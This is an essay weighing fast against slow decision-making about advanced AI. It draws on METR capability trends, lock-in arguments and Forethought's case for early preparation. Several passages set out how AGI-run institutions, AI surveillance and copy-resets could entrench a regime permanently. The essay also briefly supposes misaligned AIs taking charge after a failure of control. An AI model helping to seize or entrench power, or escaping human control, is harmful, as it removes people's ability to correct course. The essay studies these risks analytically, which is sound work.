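# Should decisions about advanced AI be made quickly or slowly?

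## What is being decided, and what do fast and slow mean?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. If they succeed, governments, companies and voters will face choices with few precedents. These include who may control such systems, whose aims the systems should serve, which new weapons states should forbid, whether digital minds would have rights, and who may own resources beyond Earth. Some of these decisions may be hard to reverse.

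Writers disagree over how quickly to make these choices. Some want to work out quickly what good and bad futures with advanced AI would look like, because they expect someone to settle the important questions soon, whether or not anyone has done that work. Others reply that hurried visions of the good society have a poor record, and that choices this large should be made by institutions that deliberate slowly, such as legislatures, courts and citizens' assemblies.

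Much of this disagreement comes from the words "fast" and "slow", which the two sides often attach to different things.

### Four speeds

"Fast" and "slow" can describe four things. The first is AI progress, or how quickly the systems gain abilities. The second is picturing futures, or how quickly people describe and compare possible good and bad outcomes before committing to any of them. The third is commitment, or how quickly people adopt a course of action, whether or not anyone can later reverse it. The fourth is how quickly they carry out a commitment on a scale that makes it hard to reverse.

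All four appear in the documents that AI companies write to govern how their models behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. These documents cover, for example, when a model should refuse a request and whose instructions take priority in a conflict.

Suppose a company wants to write a new one. In a few weeks, a small team can draft three versions, one that makes the model defer to its user, one that makes it defer to the law, and one that lets it act on its own moral judgements. For each version, the team can then describe what a country might look like after most people had consulted that kind of model for ten years. At this stage the team is only picturing futures, and nothing has changed outside the company.

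Adopting one version of the text is a commitment. It might take months of consultation, but the company can still revise the text before the next model. A version number and a review date make revision easier.

The commitment gets harder to reverse as it spreads, even though nobody decided to make it permanent. Other firms build products around the model's behavior. A ministry copies the text into its purchasing rules. The company uses the model to write and grade training material for its successors, so the old principles pass into later models without anyone choosing them again.

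The speed of AI progress determines how long a decision can take before it is out of date. If the consultation takes a year, a text written for a chatbot may end up governing a system that runs experiments in a laboratory.

A person can therefore consistently want the three drafts next month, the adoption next year, the spread later still, and slower AI progress throughout. Published arguments are often closer to this mixture than their slogans suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, belongs to the fast side and warns that by default "we simply won’t have time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error". But its concern is that technology can accelerate while human thought and the schedules of institutions stay as they are. The paper estimates that if technology moved ten times faster, people would be in the position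 of someone awake for one hour and forty minutes a day, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been different and far riskier. The paper recommends starting early on slow work, such as designing institutions, as well as adopting some policies now.

On the other side, a short post from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues for care over speed even if AI poses no risk of human extinction. The post argues that many AI futures are possible and that the first systems shape the ones that follow, so moving at top speed means taking whichever future can be reached first. This is an objection to fast AI progress and fast, large-scale execution, but it is also a reason to think quickly about where the different paths lead.

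A narrower and harder conflict remains. If AI progress leaves less time than people need to commit carefully, they must hurry the commitment, slow AI progress, or accept whatever happens without a decision. Some critics would add that picturing futures is riskier than it looks, since people can start treating a vivid picture as a plan before anyone has formally adopted it.

### The terms of the argument

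Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. Better AI finds better algorithms, which yield better AI. This loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, over many rounds. Otherwise, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop. With or without one, the paper considers it likely that a century's worth of technological progress will happen within a decade, unless people agree to slow down.

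Path dependence means that early choices affect which later outcomes are likely. For example, a company may find its old principles awkward to replace because its customers have grown used to them. Lock-in is a far stronger condition, in which an outcome has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. The company's principles would be locked in only if nobody could replace them for generations. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The review date in the company's document has option value as long as the company can still act on what the review finds.

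### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A two-hour horizon means that the tasks take people about two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

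METR's series, as charted by Globaia, a site that presents public data on AI, runs from tasks of two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. From 2023 onward the horizon has doubled every 129 days, which is about sevenfold growth a year. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cited a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year, but that figure covered a longer period.

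The 17-hour figure deserves little weight. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. The human times are also uncertain, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating them as exact. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 17 hours could be 7 or 39. The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant. It could still change if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

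On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). (R&D is research and development.) METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, above all where a computer can check the answer, but judgement lags behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter to the dispute because weighing one possible future against another takes the same kind of judgement. For now, AI seems to speed up building AI more than thinking about what to do with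 it.

A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia gives scores of 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Before the latest releases, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Continuing at that rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would give about 167 by November 2026, about seven points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. One score is weak evidence that the rise has sped up, particularly because Epoch refits the index when it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

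Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that claims about acceleration, such as "AI is improving twice as fast", need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI capability has that property. Model A may well be better than model B, but we can't tell from their scores how much better.

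That caution applies to the most striking claim of the autumn, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes the assessment's central estimate that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added, and the rise is clearest when the data include unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor), finds the report alarming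 but grants that the public models alone fit a single jump with no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement about one company.

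Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual reading of all these curves is mistaken because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers. In data from inside the AI companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A test at Epoch supports his argument. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

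Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times people with general skill, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The gap also depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, so their horizon on OpenAI's real work at 50% success is about two hours. Dividing METR's 17 hours by ten gives roughly the same result, although OpenAI's figure reflects newer models. At 80% success, a tenfold correction is not nearly enough to close the gap.

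For planning, the current length of the time horizon matters less than its growth rate. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, a 33-fold overestimate puts the forecast off by only about 21 months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. His evidence is OpenAI's figures from June to October. A few months of data from one company, at one success rate, are not enough to establish this, and OpenAI's own numbers for longer tasks show success doubling within seven months. On this evidence, it seems sensible to plan for a fast pace, but not to use the curves to predict when AGI will arrive.

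### Who wants what

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should picture futures and prepare for them now, as do writers close to it. Critics of utopianism object to choosing an ideal final state of society and steering towards it. They prefer piecemeal reform, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Defenders of public deliberation want major commitments to wait for institutions that answer to the people affected. Others would first secure good conditions for choosing and leave the final aims open, as in the philosopher William MacAskill's idea of viatopia or the proposed long reflection. Supporters of pacing want to deliberately limit how fast companies develop the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026. The Indian Express counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters,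 and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump among his opponents. Some people want AI to advance as fast as possible, because every year of delay postpones its benefits.

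## Could early choices about AI fix the course of the future?

People can undo most bad choices. A company that regrets the principles it gave a model can train another, voters can remove a government, and a legislature can repeal a law. If decisions about advanced AI work the same way, a hurried mistake will cause trouble for some years until somebody corrects it. The stakes are much higher if such a decision could lead to lock-in, which no government has ever achieved.

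Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that competently pursues almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would do it. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to shape the very long run.

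MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward word because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. A ruler who could change society at any time, but never will, produces the same result. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a feature of the future as locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. By that definition, a turning point can count as lock-in even if society keeps changing afterwards.

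### How rarely would a regime have to fall?

Suppose a regime has the same probability h of falling each year. Its expected life is then 1/h years. Its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t, because it has to survive each year in turn.

| Yearly chance of falling (h) | Expected life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
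| 2% | 50 years | 13% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

No real regime faces exactly the same risk every year, but the formula shows roughly how far the risk would have to fall. A drop from 2% to 0.01% a year is a two-hundredfold cut, and even 0.01% is far too high for a regime to last a million years.

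Cutting h from 2% to 0.01% a year would be hard because a regime can fall in several ways, and small yearly risks roughly add up. Suppose the 2% is split equally among foreign conquest, a failed succession, a coup and a popular revolt. A technology that eliminated three of these risks would still leave a risk of 0.5% a year, and the regime would be expected to last only 200 years. To get h down to 0.01%, AI would have to nearly eliminate every cause of collapse, including any that nobody has thought of.

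It isn't clear which causes have mattered most in ending or changing regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. On that estimate, immortal rulers alone would barely change a regime's yearly risk of ending. Natural disasters also add little to that risk, nearly all of which comes from people. An estimate cited in the paper puts the chance that natural disasters end civilisation at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year.

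### Greater control over the future

MacAskill sorts the mechanisms into those that give people more control over the future and those that remove disruptions to their plans.

The most important way to gain control is through institutions run by AGI. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, and builds every military and police AI to obey it and defer to the AGI in disputes. It also stores copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it restarts a stored copy to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

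A single country could use AI to fix its own course without dominating the world. Two countries could also make a treaty that AIs on both sides enforce, if each could verify what the other's AIs would do.

Finnveden and colleagues explain why such a system might not decay. A written law gives little guidance on cases its drafters never imagined, but a stored mind can judge them. Errors in digital data can also be corrected by comparing copies. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of random damage, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%.

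Even with perfect storage, an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. The paper's remedy is to reset systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a hard decision, the institution could run several untouched copies, brief each one differently and have them debate it. If an idea repeatedly destabilized the AIs, the institution could ban it. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

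Death has so far limited how long any ruler's values stay in force. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect on how long rulers stay in power, though it would not let them copy themselves.

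People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses. A dictator who could choose those preferences would need little surveillance, since the population would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, if everyone gives new minds the moral views of the day, nobody grows up to question them. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older generations die and younger ones with better ideas take over, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may depend on the same turnover.

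Finally, people might alter their own minds in ways that fix their beliefs and values. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a political extremist could make their loyalty irrevocable to prove it. Someone could even choose both to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying, which would help preserve the preference. Such choices would affect the long run only if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

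### Fewer disruptions

New inventions have often upset established powers. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which society has discovered every major technology. Well before then, better forecasting could help rulers avoid many of the mistakes that have cost others their power.

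A ruler with power over the whole world would have no foreign competitors. The ruler might still choose to step down or reconsider, but MacAskill considers this unlikely because a dictator never has to hear opposing arguments.

AI could also protect a regime from opponents at home. In Finnveden and colleagues' scenario, AIs do every job the regime depends on, so a mutiny or a general strike would no longer threaten it. The researchers also consider having a human-level AI watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. Nobody had software that could do the job, but the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. The researchers expect that much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

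Even without a single ruler, the balance of power could freeze if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks star systems might be defensible indefinitely. If so, the first division of space would affect who holds power from then on. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and an auction whoever was richest. This may be less remote than it sounds, since he estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies too.

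### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could secure lasting power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime can become permanent depends on how fast its risk of falling shrinks. Suppose its first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each stage. It has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but it will still fall eventually. If the risk per stage also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81%. To become permanent, a regime has to reduce its risk per year faster than its stages lengthen.

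This moves the important moment much earlier. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group following this path can start before it has the money or technology to make anything permanent, and before it has decided what to make permanent. MacAskill gives the example of the founders of the United States. If their country reached superintelligence first, and AI then enforced institutions based on their liberal ideas, an eighteenth-century constitution would have shaped the very long run. The same process could also serve a good purpose. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a short period of reflection could secure a longer one.

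### Three routes to a bad permanent state

A lasting state could be good, for example if it protected basic human rights. A bad one could result from a seizure of power, unplanned competition, or a well-meant agreement.

Explosive AI progress would make it easier to seize power. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, suggests that reaching the key technology a few months early could amount to a lead of several centuries. A takeover might not look like one at first, because a government that fears cheap biological weapons has a good reason to build a surveillance system that also protects the people in office. Rulers who expect to live indefinitely also have more to gain by staying in power. MacAskill fears especially bad results from a takeover because people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

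Competition could produce a bad result that no one intended. Karnofsky describes societies that control everything within their borders but still face military rivals. The hardest-working and most aggressive beings would tend to spread, until most of the galaxy's inhabitants did little except strive for resources. Every society might prefer an easier life but be unable to choose one without risking defeat by its rivals. The calculation with h doesn't capture this danger, because individual regimes could fall every fifty years while the competitive pressure that shapes their successors stayed the same.

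People who are trying to do right could also fix the course of the future. They might agree on a constitution, or on a fair way to share out outer space, and build AIs to uphold it. The AIs would then preserve its errors along with its merits. Moral views have changed a great deal and may need to change further. In the series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) warns that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake". Leaving the future open also carries a risk, since a later fascist regime could take control of it.

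Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse. A strong world authority could restrain destructive competition, but it would also attract people seeking power, and it could enforce a mistaken agreement everywhere. The economist Robin Hanson raises this problem in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He thinks values would converge much faster under a body that could regulate competition than under competition itself. Spreading power widely makes a takeover harder but lets the competition continue. People who want to avoid lock-in therefore also have to judge which route to it is most likely.

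### The first future and the best one

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts post on care over speed, argues that the first future within reach might be far from the best, even if extinction were impossible. She would expect events to unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were a brain emulation, meaning a working computer copy of a human brain, than if it resembled GPT. She thinks people may now be at a rare point from which they could reach very different futures. Those who want maximum speed are therefore assuming that the first one they can reach is good enough, as well as that the way there is safe.

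*Katja Grace* (2024), a New Savanna blog post that reprints and agrees with Grace's argument, describes a smaller case of early choices limiting later ones. Heavy investment in large language models leaves less money for other designs. The post describes the effect on education as more worrying. If a whole generation of researchers learns only the current methods, hardly anyone will be left to teach the alternatives. That would be hard to reverse, though it falls far short of lock-in.

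Grace's premise that possible futures differ widely seems right. Vinding (2022) notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that even in such a future, some regions might make decisions much as democracies do, while others might resemble autocracies. But this variety also slightly weakens Grace's conclusion, because a poor first step in one region need not determine what happens in others.

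The larger gap in the argument is the step from "the first future may not be the best" to "going slower would lead to a better one". The second claim requires that people can tell, at least roughly, which futures are better and have some means of steering towards them. Otherwise, going slower leads to a different future, with no reason to expect it to be better.

### Do the objections defeat the thesis?

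The simplest objection to lock-in is that many past rulers wanted their order to last forever and none succeeded. MacAskill replies that history could still settle, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then comes to rest. Past rulers failed for particular reasons, such as death, disloyal soldiers and foreign armies, and AI might remove those reasons. This is a fair answer to the claim that history rules out lock-in, but it isn't positive evidence for lock-in, because no regime has yet had the technology. The historical record shows that regimes used to have a high chance of ending, but not how far AI could lower that chance.

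Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change. Software doesn't age, but it "rots" as the systems around it change. The resets and supervision that Finnveden and colleagues propose partly answer this objection, because AIs, unlike cities, can be restored to an earlier copy. But an AI that the institution constantly resets will understand a changing world less and less. Letting its AIs learn carries some risk of drift, while stopping them makes the institution stagnate, which is sustainable only if it has no serious rivals.

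Whether a society drifts therefore depends partly on whether it has rivals. Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he sees three ways it might end. One developer could get far enough ahead to rule alone, the great powers could divide up space and keep to the agreement, or settled territory could turn out to be very hard to attack. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources elsewhere in the solar system. The energy available there is perhaps a billion times what reaches Earth as sunlight, so the leader might outgrow everyone else without fighting.

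Hanson is sceptical that one AI project could suddenly leave all others behind. Whether this could happen is probably the central disagreement. If leads stay small, rivals can catch up by copying, spying and forming alliances, and a regime that freezes its own development will lose to them. Most of the other obstacles to lock-in become much easier to overcome if one project gains a decisive lead.

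No one knows how to give an advanced AI a chosen goal and be sure that the goal will hold in new situations. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes one version of this worry from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that you can't predict much about what a mind will want in new situations from how it was trained. Finnveden and colleagues agree that the problem is unsolved, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. They argue that human-level AI would be enough, and that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid anyone to run less reliable systems. They are confident in their claims about preserving information and preventing outside disruption. They are less sure about aligning AI and stopping drift, and can't rule out every source of drift.

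They add that a failure to control AI would probably leave misaligned AIs in charge rather than return people to ordinary politics. That would be a disaster for humans, but the outcome might not be stable. If people can't give an AI lasting goals, an AI may also be unable to give them to its successors. The paper doesn't try to settle whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover.

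### How soon could it happen?

One argument for expecting lock-in eventually is that an open society could close in any year, and once closed it may never reopen. If the chance of closing is 0.1% each year, the chance of closing within a thousand years is 63%. This is a reason to care about the distant future, but very little reason to decide anything quickly.

The case for urgency depends on AI developing quickly. MacAskill cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045. A summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years. He expects about a third of the variance in how good the future could be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction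 or AI takeover. He says he isn't confident in any of this, and the figure is a personal judgement that nobody can test against past cases.

Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century. Even without it, he argues, people would still be living through their last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. AI could also have lasting effects that fall far short of lock-in. If it lowered a regime's yearly risk of falling from 2% to 0.5%, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from 13% to 61%, and it would probably outlive everyone who had a say in creating it.

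## Why try to picture good and bad futures quickly?

The case for picturing good and bad futures quickly, before lasting choices about AI arrive, has three premises.

1. Advanced AI may present people with many consequential choices in rapid succession.
2. Good answers to such choices take time to prepare, often more time than will remain once a choice has arrived.
3. If nobody has worked out what to aim for, markets and rivalry between states will decide the outcome, and there is little reason to expect a good one.

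If all three hold, people should start picturing futures now, even if they commit to nothing for years.

### A century of progress in a decade

The first premise comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Their forecast of a century's progress in a decade starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI labour grows much faster because companies keep buying more computing power and learning to run each model more cheaply. In early 2025, the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AIs each year as the year before.

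This matters little to science while AIs can do only a small part of a researcher's job. But if AIs one day contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined, total research effort would then grow at close to the AI rate.

Doubling research effort doesn't double progress, because the easy discoveries come first and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century's progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, which means nearly doubling every year. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, for a total of 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold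 over the decade, a thousand times the growth required.

With a margin that large, moderate errors in the growth rates hardly matter. The forecast depends much more on whether AIs can match human researchers at all, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think fairly likely within a decade or two. METR found that current models have poor judgement, which is a reason for doubt. The forecast also depends on how much physical experiments slow progress, and the tenfold allowance for them is a rough guess. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, MacAskill says that an ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy would take 70 years, and that new drugs would still have to go through human trials. He also admits that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, don't share many of his views.

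The paper's answer is that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be right, but a decade of astonishing progress in mathematics and ordinary progress in engineering would force fewer hard choices than "a century in a decade" suggests. It would bring AI persuasion and surveillance, but perhaps not new weapons or asteroid mines.

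To show what the full version would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires dissolve, 30 newly independent states form within a year. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

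This shows why the number of decisions matters as well as the difficulty of each one, though it isn't evidence that such a decade will happen. The people who handled the missile crisis had lived with nuclear weapons for 17 years, but in the compressed version they would have had less than two years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Familiar examples are losing control to AI and a dictator using AI to seize power. A less familiar one is that a state or company might secretly build an armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, since all of them would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Another is how to give AIs political representation, if some deserve it. Giving each copy one vote would hand most of the power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. The list also includes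 opportunities, such as AI brokers that help rival countries find and verify agreements, because missing them would make the future worse too.

As with the routes to lock-in, a remedy for one challenge can worsen another. For example, putting all AGI development into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but give great power to whoever ran it.

### Why preparation has to start early

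Countries take years to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn a new subject, however fast technology moves. Rules can also last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027. A rule written for asteroid mining could become the precedent for much larger claims.

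Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Before either country has superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources it brings to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. They would therefore need to make the deal early, and each would need some assurance that the other would keep it, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

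Preparation can also mean settling a hard case in advance. Suppose a company trains an AI both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders, and the President then orders something that might be unconstitutional. How sure must the AI be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses? If the company hasn't considered the question, the answer will depend on whatever habits the AI picked up in training.

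But early preparation faces a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

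AI may leave less time between the two stages. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that companies can now release a new model to billions of people with a software update. They can withdraw it the same way, but only until too many others depend on it.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to think further ahead. He advised keeping technologies easy to correct, so that people could discover their mistakes and fix them. On that view, early thinking is most useful for finding out which choices would be hard to reverse.

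The political scientist John Kingdon gives a more encouraging account of what early work can achieve. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He found that major change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal already exists, and the political mood favours action. These moments, which he called policy windows, close quickly, so officials tend to take up proposals that somebody has already developed. Supporters of urban mass transit, for instance, promoted it first as a solution to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and then to the energy crisis.

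If a frightening AI accident opened such a window, legislators would probably turn to whatever proposals were ready. This is a good reason to prepare, but Kingdon's example also shows that the advantage goes to people with a finished proposal, whether or not it is the best one. It would be safer if several groups with different aims had proposals ready and critics had already had time to attack them.

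### Why avoiding disaster is not enough

MacAskill states the third premise in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), where he argues that without a positive vision, society risks ending up with whatever markets and geopolitics produce. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes the future that AI companies are heading for as "a void" and says he too has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

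Even a government that relied on markets by default, as an economist might suggest, would have to picture good and bad futures. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. But that outcome can leave nearly everything with the people who started out richest, and the ideal conditions exclude monopolies and uncompensated harm to others. The government would therefore have to work out how to stop one company from monopolizing superintelligence and how to tax the harms. Nobody has proved a comparable result about rivalry between states.

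Still, people could aim only to avoid disasters, which are much easier to agree on than good futures, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains. This survey of written proposals was published in 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Nearly every value system condemns extinction, mass suffering and permanent loss of control. To describe a good future, people have to choose among a huge number of arrangements and rank goods that they value differently. For example, a devout believer and a committed atheist may want very different societies, though both need to be alive and free to build them.

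A commenter on another forum post, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, makes the same claim about human values in general and calls it empirical. The claim is plausible, but a survey of a large and varied group of people would be better evidence than either post.

Futures that avoid catastrophe vary enormously in quality, and many are poor. Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026) gives MacAskill's view that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as making survival certain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future it then reaches is 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while doubling the quality of that future instead would raise it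 to 16%.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If surviving futures were typically 90% as good as the best, instead of 10%, the expected value would start at 72%. Eliminating catastrophe would raise it to 90%, while making every surviving future perfect would raise it only to 80%. MacAskill's conclusion depends on his claim that the best futures are a narrow target that humanity would probably miss. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous world is already nearly as good as possible has much less reason to look beyond survival.

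Even people who care only about avoiding disasters can disagree about precautions, because different disasters call for different ones. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, people who most fear the misuse of AI tend to accept more concentrated power, since a few strong authorities could police misuse. People who most fear lock-in want power spread widely, even if that leaves some chaos. Wanting to avoid disaster can't settle this disagreement, so they also have to compare the futures each precaution would lead to.

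Piecemeal reform raises the same difficulty. Forethought gives the example of choosing between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Both address an urgent problem, but if people can't do both, they need some idea of where they want to end up.

### What the existing visions leave out

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the main proposals into five groups, which people can combine.

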